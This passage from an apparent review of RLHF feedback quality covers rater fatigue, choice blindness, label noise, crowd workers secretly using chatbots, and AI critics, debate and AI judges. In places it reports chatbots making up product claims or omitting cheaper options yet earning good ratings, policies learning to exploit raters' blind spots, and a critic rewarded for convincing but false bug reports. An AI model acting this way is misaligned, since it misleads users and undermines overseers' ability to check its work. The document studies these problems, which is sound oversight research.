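| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
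|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings hardly distinguished the two chatbots, although one led to much worse decisions. Those ratings correlated with true quality for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other (p = 0.47). This comes close to directly measuring feedback degradation in real people, but the study didn't include the original model, so it can't show how informative their ratings would have been before training.

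The purchases were also imaginary, the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants took about five minutes. Buyers can easily check a requirement such as 3D after a purchase, but it is much harder to establish whether somebody received good advice about a career or a marriage.

### What later ratings cost and what they miss

By the time a user knows whether advice was good, the developer may have replaced the model, and many other things will have affected the outcome. Fewer people are likely to respond to a request for a rating months later. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would run into the same difficulties. Simulating the consequences avoids the wait and spares people the harm of bad advice, but the evaluator then judges predicted consequences instead of real ones.

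Any cut-off also leaves out what happens afterwards. Suppose the benefit at each step can vary by at most R, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it. *RLHS* shows that the consequences left out after N steps can change the difference between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) · R ÷ (1 − γ)

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 for an immediate rating, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A slightly later rating may therefore be little better than an immediate one. It can even be worse. In the action-advice setting, users rated the chatbot after their risky choice had gone well but before any harm appeared, and those ratings trained the policy to encourage the choice.

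Users also can't judge alternatives that they never learn about. *RLHS* reports a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only A. The customer bought it and it suited them, so a later rating would probably be favourable despite the extra $180. *RLHS* also tests a version that shows the evaluator the features of every option. That is possible in a simulated shop, but real customers seldom get such a list.

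A later rating can also reward luck. If option C in the television example had happened to play 3D films, the customer would have been delighted with a chatbot that made up that claim. Averaging over many outcomes reduces this problem, but made-up claims that usually turn out to be true will still earn good ratings.

The person who rates the advice may not be the person it harms. If a chatbot sides with someone in a quarrel, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, that user might still be satisfied with the advice months later, while the other person is still waiting for an apology.

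## Tired, stressed and inattentive raters

Labels can also get worse because raters get tired or upset, lose interest, or have no real opinion to report. These problems would occur without any optimisation, but optimisation can make them more harmful if it leaves raters with harder comparisons.

### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with a different one. Psychologists first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested it on the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs of AI replies from a public preference dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw the chosen reply alone on a new page and were asked to justify their choice. Four times each, they saw the rejected reply instead, under a heading that called it their choice.

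Participants didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. One participant had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Some participants noticed a swap without objecting, though. Nine of the 39 described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and some justifications fitted the original choice better than the reply on the screen.

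The experiment suggests that asking raters to explain or confirm their choices is a poor way to catch slips, because most people will defend whatever choice the screen shows as theirs. It doesn't show that raters' labels are wrong, because the software recorded each choice before the swap. However, participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct warning about label quality.

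Wu gave 15 AI judges a similar test. Each model chose a reply and gave its reasons, then read a calm message stating that it had preferred the other reply. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The test was easier than the human one because the models could look back at their own reasoning. When they first answered with only a letter, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted the false statement.

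Models gave way far more often under open pressure. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but argued that the other reply was much better, the median rate of giving way across 13 models was 91.4%. Rating software doesn't normally send judges counterarguments, so this matters mainly where a person discusses a verdict with the model before recording it.

### Training on flipped labels

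Wu tested how much label error reward models can tolerate by flipping between 10% and 50% of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and training models on the results. Wu measured signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. This gap halved with 16.3% of labels wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% wrong for a model with 2 billion. Accuracy barely changed: for the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and was still above 61% with 30% flipped.

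The halving is a limited problem because the better reply still has the higher score. If raters prefer one reply 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the two scores 2.9 points apart. Flipping 16.3% of the labels at random lowers the rate to 80% and the gap to 1.4. A developer could also undo much of the change by halving β, because the trained policy depends on the score divided by β.

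Random flips still do harm when data are limited, because some replies end up in the wrong order. A best-of-n test on 200 prompts used the reward model trained on unaltered labels as the gold standard. By that standard, the gain from choosing among up to 64 replies shrank as more labels were corrupted, and vanished when half were wrong. The scores given by models trained on corrupted labels kept rising with n, but even meaningless scores would do this, since the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of eight.

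Errors concentrated on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, both reward models lost almost all their signal. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute more to what a reward model learns. In Bradley-Terry training, a pair's influence is proportional to the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. That probability is 50% when the model scores both replies equally and 5% when it already scores the better reply three points higher.

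That explains why correct labels on close pairs are valuable, but not why flipping them was worse, because a flipped label on a pair three points apart would have an influence of 95%. The test was also harsher than real fatigue, because Wu reversed every label in the affected group, whereas a tired rater who guesses will still get about half right.

### Fatigue over hours and weeks

There is little direct evidence about when raters tire. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) says in one sentence of its conclusion that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour. But the study compared two labelling tools with ten participants and didn't measure fatigue. Sessions lasted about 75 minutes, of which participants spent only 50 labelling, and they labelled more items in the second half of the task than in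 the first.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students over a longer period. The students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The overall figure of 0.76 hides this decline because it counts as "excellent" by the usual convention.

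The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students. The researchers interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But a random sequence with the dataset's final mix of labels would have an average run of about 1.6, so a modest shift towards one label could produce the same increase.

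The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the gap was more than a day. Later batches had longer gaps, which Abdulmumin and colleagues link to deadlines and exams. Speed didn't explain the falling agreement, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable.

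The delay may not have caused the lower agreement. Students who reached the same tweet within a minute of each other were presumably working at the same time and might have talked, although the software hid their labels. Whatever the cause, agreement between raters can fall sharply over a project even when the material isn't getting harder, because no model was being optimised here and tweet length made almost no difference to agreement.

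### Rater state bias as a hypothesis

Errors from tiredness do more lasting damage if many raters err in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress could cause such shared errors. They hypothesise that distressed raters come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, and that models then learn to give such replies.

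Stress might build up in preference raters who also do safety labelling, where they see violent or abusive material, or who compare conversations about abuse or self-harm. Raters at the same company share schedules, rules and material, so their judgments could shift together.

Optimisation can turn a small shift in ratings into a large shift in the policy. Suppose 20% of ratings come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply because of the strain. A pair that would otherwise split evenly then splits 53 to 47, and the validating reply's score rises by 0.12 relative to the other. With β = 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds in its favour by e^1.2, about 3.3, so a policy that previously gave the two replies equally often would choose the validating one 77% of the time.

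Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, and it adds less information than hiring the same number of independent raters would. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, their labels carry only as much statistical information as those of about 48 independent raters.

None of this is evidence that the bias exists. The reports of psychological strain come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and few come from preference rating. The numbers in the example are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions, the most direct being that a rater's preference for unconditional validation should grow with exposure to distressing material. Only someone with a company's internal records can check this. Outsiders can test whether models validate more strongly on prompts about distress or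 loneliness than on neutral ones, but a positive result would be weaker evidence, because a company might have designed its model to do so. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

### Ratings without a settled preference

Some inconsistent labels come from people who have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one rater who gave the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with an offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

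Such cases are extreme, but smaller inconsistencies are common. The researchers looked for similar items that the same person had rated, and counted scores that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent. The rate was 20% in a dataset of ratings of AI replies and 36% in one of harm ratings. They then examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange inconsistently. In 25 cases, they judged that the content gave no basis for a preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, the rater seemed to have made up an opinion on the spot. For example, a rater can find a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model balanced one day and evasive the next.

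Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies, though Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Scores out of 100 may also exaggerate the problem for RLHF, because a rater can use the scale differently from day to day and still choose the same reply from a pair.

These errors may not cancel out, since the less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings. Some of that correlation could be an artefact of the scale, because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent. If the correlation is real, a developer can't easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring, because raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

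### Harder comparisons as the policy improves

Optimisation could make all these problems worse. As a policy is optimised, its replies become more alike and often longer, so raters must read more to find a smaller difference.

Meta's report on its chat model, *Llama 2* (2023), gives figures for 14 successive batches of comparisons, over 1.4 million in all. Average reply length grew from 159 tokens to 259, with a temporary drop partway through. Assuming three quarters of a word per token, a rater had to read about 530 words per comparison in the first batch and 950 in the last, including the earlier conversation and both replies. The share of comparisons that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" grew as the model improved. The prompts also seem to have become harder, so training may not have caused all the extra length.

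Raters' labels were less consistent when the two replies were close in quality. On *Llama 2*'s helpfulness data, the reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called one reply significantly better, and 54.7% when the rater had called the difference negligible or was unsure. Raters also agreed with each other more often when the replies were more distinct. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports a similar pattern for single answers in Korean, which two annotators each scored from 1 to 5. They agreed most often about the worst answers and least often about the best.

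Bai and colleagues' reward model also agreed less often with crowdworkers about newer policies' replies. This may be because good replies are hard to tell apart, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists two other possible reasons: the training data contain fewer very good replies, and two high-scoring replies will tend to have similar scores. Having too few training examples would make the reward model less accurate even if raters judged perfectly.

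The crowdworkers also changed during that project. The researchers think the workers' quality probably improved, which would have partly hidden any decline. When the researchers first reviewed the crowdworkers' work, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data, so a change in a few of them could have had a large effect.

A better test gives raters the same kind of comparison throughout a project. OpenAI did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model, so a change in how often raters preferred the human summaries would suggest that the raters had changed. The rate stayed constant within noise, which is evidence against a large drift in raters' standards. It is weaker evidence against growing carelessness, because random errors pull the rate towards 50% and would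 be hard to detect if it was already close to that.

Harder comparisons also don't stop progress. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's models for social chat, trained mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Engagement can rise without a gain in true quality, but the ratings evidently still carried information about what users would respond to.

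Together, the developers' reports support the claim that comparisons get closer as the policy improves, but they don't show that raters get worse at judging the same comparison. An increase in errors on a newer policy isn't evidence of tiredness either, because the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment made more mistakes with the trained policy without any sign that they were trying less hard.

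### What a close comparison costs

The edge in a set of labels is the share that favour the better reply minus the share that favour the worse one. If raters prefer the better reply 75% of the time, the edge is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If they prefer it 55% of the time and a random 20% of labels are then flipped, the share favouring it is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53, and the edge is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06.

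Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number of labels needed to detect an edge grows with 1/edge². Detecting an edge of 0.06 therefore takes about 70 times as many labels as detecting an edge of 0.5, since (0.5/0.06)² ≈ 70.

| Raters prefer the better reply | Labels flipped | Edge | Labels needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 0.50 | 1 |
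| 75% | 20% | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| 55% | 0% | 0.10 | 25 |
| 55% | 20% | 0.06 | 69 |

Most of the increase in the number of labels needed comes from how similar the replies are. Flipping a fifth of the labels multiplies that number by less than three, while moving from a 75% preference to a 55% preference multiplies it by 25. If optimisation makes replies more alike, it can increase the number of labels needed far more than random carelessness does.

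In practice fewer ratings are needed, because a reward model learns from many prompts at once and doesn't need every pair to be settled separately. Getting a close pair wrong also matters less if the replies really are about equally good. But two long, polished replies can look equally good to a rater even when one of them contains a serious error.

Random flips are also the mildest kind of error. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons a tired rater doesn't read the replies and picks the longer one, which happens to be worse. If attentive raters prefer the better reply 75% of the time, it still wins 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of comparisons. If the replies are so similar that attentive raters prefer the better one only 55% of the time, it wins 44%, and the reward model learns to rank the worse reply higher, however many labels the developer collects. The same level of fatigue does little harm when replies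 are easy to tell apart but can reverse the ranking when they are similar. This is probably the most important way optimisation could make ordinary fatigue degrade feedback.

### Easier tasks and shorter sessions

Shorter sessions may help, but the studies described here didn't compare session lengths, and the evidence for the one-hour figure is too weak to justify a limit. Better evidence supports making each judgment easier. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

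Better software may also help. Henley and Piorkowski's participants reported less mental effort when they used a tool with built-in instructions instead of a spreadsheet, and they labelled about as many items. Nie and colleagues showed annotators only the character's description, the conversation and the replies to judge. They also removed pairs of replies that differed greatly in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model couldn't rely on those features.

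### Monitoring and paying raters

A developer can monitor raters by having an expert check some of their labels, or by giving them some items twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare the two methods. (This is a different group from Liu, Shi and Sun, who wrote the 2026 survey.) In their model, a rater judges a share η of items carefully and guesses on the rest. Then

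chance of giving the same answer twice = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

chance of agreeing with the expert = 1/2 + η·c/2

Here δ measures how inconsistent even a careful rater is, and c measures how strongly the rater and the expert lean the same way. If each would choose reply A over reply B 75% of the time, c is 0.25. The table compares a rater who is careful on 95% of items with one who is careful on 80%.

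| Method | Agreement at 95% careful | Agreement at 80% careful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert check, c = 0.25 | 61.9% | 60.0% | 1.9 points |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.1 | 92.8% | 86.0% | 6.8 points |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.64 | 67.1% | 64.4% | 2.7 points |

With δ at 0.1, repeated items separate the two raters much more clearly. Expert checks work poorly because two careful people often disagree about a close pair. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to get the error rate down to a reasonable level. A rater might produce only about 1,000 labels a week.

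The advantage depends on careful raters being consistent, and they may not be. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice after three days in 68% of cases. If they judged every item carefully, δ would have to be 0.64 to produce that figure, and repeated items would then reveal little, as the last row of the table shows. Repeating only clear pairs would help, but it would test attention only on the easiest comparisons. Repetition also cannot catch a rater who always picks the longer reply.

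*Golden questions*, which have known answers, can catch raters who habitually choose the longer reply, if that reply is sometimes clearly wrong. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using them to motivate annotators, and notes that noise in preference labels often exceeds 20%. Some of that noise comes from legitimate differences in preference rather than carelessness.

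A developer that can measure how carefully raters work can tie their pay to it. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured agreement. Both achieve less than the developer could if it observed care directly, but the shortfall shrinks faster under proportional pay as more items are monitored. With four times as many monitored items, it drops to about a quarter of its original size under proportional pay and to slightly less than half under the bonus. These results are theoretical, and the paper supports them with calculations on existing data rather than a trial with paid raters.

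Pay can only reward what the checks measure, so a rater who passes the work to a chatbot might still score well on repeated items. Raters who try hard can also be fooled, as Wen and colleagues' readers were despite earning more for correct verdicts.

### Using labels that may be wrong

Developers can also ask raters how sure they are and use the answers in training. *Llama 2* trained its reward model to score two replies further apart when raters had called one significantly better. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, but average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to between 62.9% and 63.0%.

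Discarding doubtful labels seems to be a mistake, at least when the raters are well trained. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model did better when they were included. Excluding workers who often disagreed with others didn't help either. A label that is right 55% of the time still carries a little information, and it may compare the kind of closely matched responses that the reward model most needs to learn to tell apart.

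Noise-robust losses change the training formula to allow for wrong labels. In a simple version, the developer assumes that, say, 20% of labels are flipped at random. If a reply wins 53% of the recorded comparisons, the true preference p must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.53, which gives p = 55%. This corrects the estimated size of the preference but doesn't recover the information lost to the flipped labels, so the developer still needs the extra labels.

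The correction also depends on the errors being random. In the example of tired raters who pick the longer reply, the better reply won 44% of comparisons, although attentive raters preferred it 55% of the time. The correction would lower the estimate to 40%, even further from the true figure. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar objection to relying on more elaborate noise models, because a label from someone with no opinion should be treated differently from one that depends on how the question was worded. To correct a systematic error, the developer needs to know which way the raters lean, and can't learn this from the labels alone.

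## Raters who work with AI

A tired or bored rater can save effort by asking a chatbot for the answer. Developers usually forbid this, but some build AI assistants for their raters, and many now let AI models label outputs without a rater.

### Raters who secretly use chatbots

The first estimates of chatbot use among crowd workers date from 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. A classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries flagged between 33% and 46% of the 46 summaries they received, depending on the threshold used. A month later, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on another platform,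 Prolific, had used a chatbot. In a further test with 720 workers, directly asking people not to use chatbots and showing the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers who left clear evidence of chatbot use, such as traces of ChatGPT's web page in their pasted text, only 11 admitted it.

A more recent survey, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), questioned 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using chatbots, including 60% of those with more than five years' experience. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and implausibly fast work. The survey didn't measure how many workers cheated, and researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond.

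All three studies concern written text. A rater who only picks reply A or reply B leaves no writing to examine, and nobody has a comparable estimate for preference ratings. However, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, says it removes anyone it catches. Instructions for checking contractors' work forbid detection software as unreliable and tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead. Part of the contractors' job is to check that ChatGPT's replies aren't too sycophantic, and a contractor who hands this check to a chatbot replaces human judgement with a chatbot's.

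This creates a feedback loop in which the reward model learns a chatbot's preferences from labels the developer believes are human, the policy learns from the reward model, and the next raters may use that policy to do their work. Suppose attentive raters prefer a correct reply to a flattering one 60% of the time, while the chatbot picks the correct reply 10% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from the chatbot, the correct reply wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks the flattering reply higher.

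Removing raters who often disagree with the others would make this worse. In the example, a rater who uses a chatbot agrees with a randomly chosen rater 54% of the time, while an attentive rater does so only 49% of the time.

### Detecting copied answers without an answer key

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores people's answers by how well they predict somebody else's. In a simple version, a rater gains points for agreeing with another rater on the same question and loses points for agreeing when their answers are to different questions. A rater who always picks the first reply agrees equally often in both cases and scores zero.

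Raters who use a chatbot can game this score because they agree with one another on each question. To correct for this, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer also ask a chatbot the same questions. When comparing raters' answers to different questions, the developer then uses only questions on which the chatbot gave the same answer.

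Suppose the chatbot picks A for half the questions and B for the other half, and attentive raters agree with it 60% of the time and with each other 70% of the time. Copiers always give the chatbot's answer.

| Pair of raters | Agreement, same question | Agreement, different questions | Simple score | Agreement, different questions with the same chatbot answer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
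| Two attentive raters | 70% | 50% | 20 | 52% | 18 |
| One attentive, one copier | 60% | 50% | 10 | 60% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 50% | 50 | 100% | 0 |

Under the simple score, copying pays better than working once more than a fifth of raters copy. Under the corrected score, copying earns nothing.

The zeros depend on the developer's chatbot giving exactly the same answers as the copiers' chatbot. Real models vary from one run to the next, and Zhang and colleagues found that some correlation remained even when both sets of answers came from the same model, and often more when they came from different models. But when the developer used the same model as the copiers, two human raters still had more in common with each other than a chatbot had with a human. That is enough to catch raters who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly, but not a rater who does the work and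 then blends the result with the chatbot's answer. A developer who doesn't know which chatbot the raters use can calculate the score for several and take the lowest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the preference dataset that *Whose Gold?* also used, replacing some raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. Given one original rater and one cheat, the corrected score ranked the original rater higher 85% of the time on average, against 65% to 70% for four other methods. Some original raters still scored below the typical cheat, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work more closely but not to dismiss them.

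The score also doesn't distinguish shared judgments from shared mistakes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honest answers are only one stable outcome of peer prediction, and that uninformative answers can be rewarded just as much. If raters all pick the longer reply and the chatbot doesn't, they score highly because the chatbot's answers can't explain their agreement.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

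Rating can also be designed to include AI help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied how people and an AI model could check facts together. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

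The AI checker was a version of Gemini that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached that verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual raters from Prolific averaged 75.1%, and the majority vote of several raters reached 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

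The gain comes from the AI's accuracy falling more than the humans' on the uncertain sentences. Going by these figures, the AI was right about 92% of the time on the other 1,638 sentences, and the human majority about 82%. On the uncertain sentences, the AI's accuracy was 32 points lower and the human majority's only 11. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they tested it, which slightly inflates the result, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone. The method also needs an AI whose confidence tracks its accuracy, and many models' confidence does not.

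### Why evidence helped more than verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was least certain about. Nine groups of raters each saw a different selection from the AI's output, and a tenth group worked without help. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is inferred from the study's other figures.

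| What raters saw | AI verdict correct | AI verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The verdict and reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on nearly 40% of these sentences, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Showing raters only the search results and quotations helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and was the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy.

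Raters can adopt a verdict without checking it, but with quotations they have to reach their own conclusion. Raters who saw the quotations also spent much longer on each sentence than unassisted raters, perhaps because they followed the links.

Raters relied too much on the AI's verdict when it came with a confidence score, while the effect of a verdict alone was not quite significant. Siding with the AI looks sensible at a score of 60%, because it seems more likely right than wrong, but a rater who always did so would be right 60.5% of the time on these sentences, less often than an unassisted rater. Raters over-relied on the AI despite warnings that it could be wrong and a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy.

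When a new group of raters used the quotations, their majority votes were 91.3% accurate on the whole set, compared with 89.3% for the unassisted version. Some of that difference is probably due to experience, because the later run was open to people who had taken part before. Comparing 73.3% with 67.3% gives a fairer measure of what the quotations added, because those groups worked at the same time and shared no members.

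The benefit faded as raters gained practice. In a third wave, unassisted individual accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Sending those sentences to people still helped, and gave 90.3% accuracy without any assistance. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters may therefore end up using it with experienced raters whose accuracy it lowers.

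### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic reads an output and describes its faults, and the rater then judges the output with that list in hand. The best-known example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviewed code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it with RLHF in these steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
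2. They compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing what the bug was.
3. A reward model learned to predict their ratings, and the critic trained against it.

The first step gives contractors a partial answer key. Without it, they might prefer a critique for its style, miss a serious problem that the critique also missed, or fail to check an obscure claim.

CriticGPT found far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who took about 50 minutes per review. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.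 They mostly deleted false alarms and seldom added problems that CriticGPT had missed.

Later work tries to train critics without human ratings of every critique. One method rewards a critic when another model uses its advice and reaches the right answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that this makes critics' advice more helpful but does little to improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that training can collapse. For example, a critic that always outputs "check your working" can earn reward without being able to detect mistakes. The paper proposes a two-stage training method that improves both helpfulness and the ability to judge answers. The ability to judge answers matters more to a human rater, who has to decide whether the output is right.

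Critics may be useful even when they are weaker than the model they review. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weak models' critiques improved stronger models' answers to reasoning questions, and training on the better critiques improved the stronger models over time. A weak critic only has to suggest a useful change, not solve the whole problem. The gains depended on the quality of the critiques, so a developer needs some way to filter out misleading ones.

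### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find every flaw alone. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as the text of a story. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little, and extra rounds of argument didn't help.

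Their own study included a single-round version, in which raters saw two complete AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters were 64.9% accurate on the uncertain sentences, not significantly below the 67.3% of unassisted raters. Showing both verdicts prevented over-reliance, since raters did no worse than unassisted raters when the AI's main verdict was wrong. But they also did no better when it was right, so they may have ignored the arguments.

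This was a weak test of debate. Nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, the debaters couldn't answer each other, and raters had twice as much to read as with the next longest form of assistance. It does suggest that presenting two opposing arguments isn't enough to make debate work.

### Assistants with the same blind spots

A critic or debater can only help with errors that it recognises. OpenAI trained CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT in the same study from the same starting model, so they may well have shared some blind spots. Two debaters built from one model could likewise both miss a mistake.

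Optimisation makes the blind spots that raters share with an AI critic more important. Suppose that raters alone accept 30% of wrong outputs, and that the critic catches 80% of wrong outputs. If raters reject everything the critic catches, they accept only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of wrong outputs. The policy then trains on their ratings and stops making the errors that the critic catches. The critic misses all the remaining errors, so raters again accept 30% of them, or more if they assume that an output is correct when the critic finds no error.

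The policy may still have improved, because it makes fewer kinds of error. But the policy can replace errors the critic catches with errors it misses, as happened in the filtered booking experiment by Williams and colleagues. Jain and colleagues tested their assistant on a fixed set of sentences, so the gains they measured might shrink if a policy were trained against the assisted ratings.

An assistant trained to win raters' approval can itself mislead them. CriticGPT's reward came from contractors' overall ratings of its critiques. The contractors knew which bug had been inserted into the code, which helped them check whether a critique had found it, but not whether the critique's other claims were true. A critic could therefore be rewarded for convincingly reporting a bug that doesn't exist.

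The researchers also selected the fact-checking assistant's output partly for human approval. Among the runs that reached the most common verdict, they showed raters the one that scored highest with a reward model trained on human preferences. When the verdict was wrong, raters therefore probably saw one of the more appealing arguments for it. This may have added to the over-reliance, but the researchers didn't compare the selected runs with randomly chosen ones.

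### Replacing raters with AI judges

The accuracy figures are a good argument for replacing ordinary raters with AI. The AI fact-checker beat the average individual rater by nearly 13 points, and an AI judge can run around the clock without getting tired. Replacing raters saves even more on long tasks, such as judging the computer-use recordings in *AgentHorizon*.

Developers already use AI judges for preference labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a range of language models labelled comparisons using nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight examples from a trusted set of labelled comparisons. Unlike when raters secretly use chatbots, developers can know which model produced each label, so they can compare its labels with human verdicts, measure its biases and replace it.

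AI judges can also be unreliable in their own ways. In Wu's choice-blindness test, several accepted a false account of their own earlier verdict. Consistency is a drawback when a judge is wrong. Different people make partly different mistakes, which is why the majority vote of Jain and colleagues' raters beat the average rater by more than five points. A thousand labels from a single judge may all contain the same mistake, and a policy can learn to exploit it in every output. Because AI judgments are cheap, developers can also optimise much harder against them.

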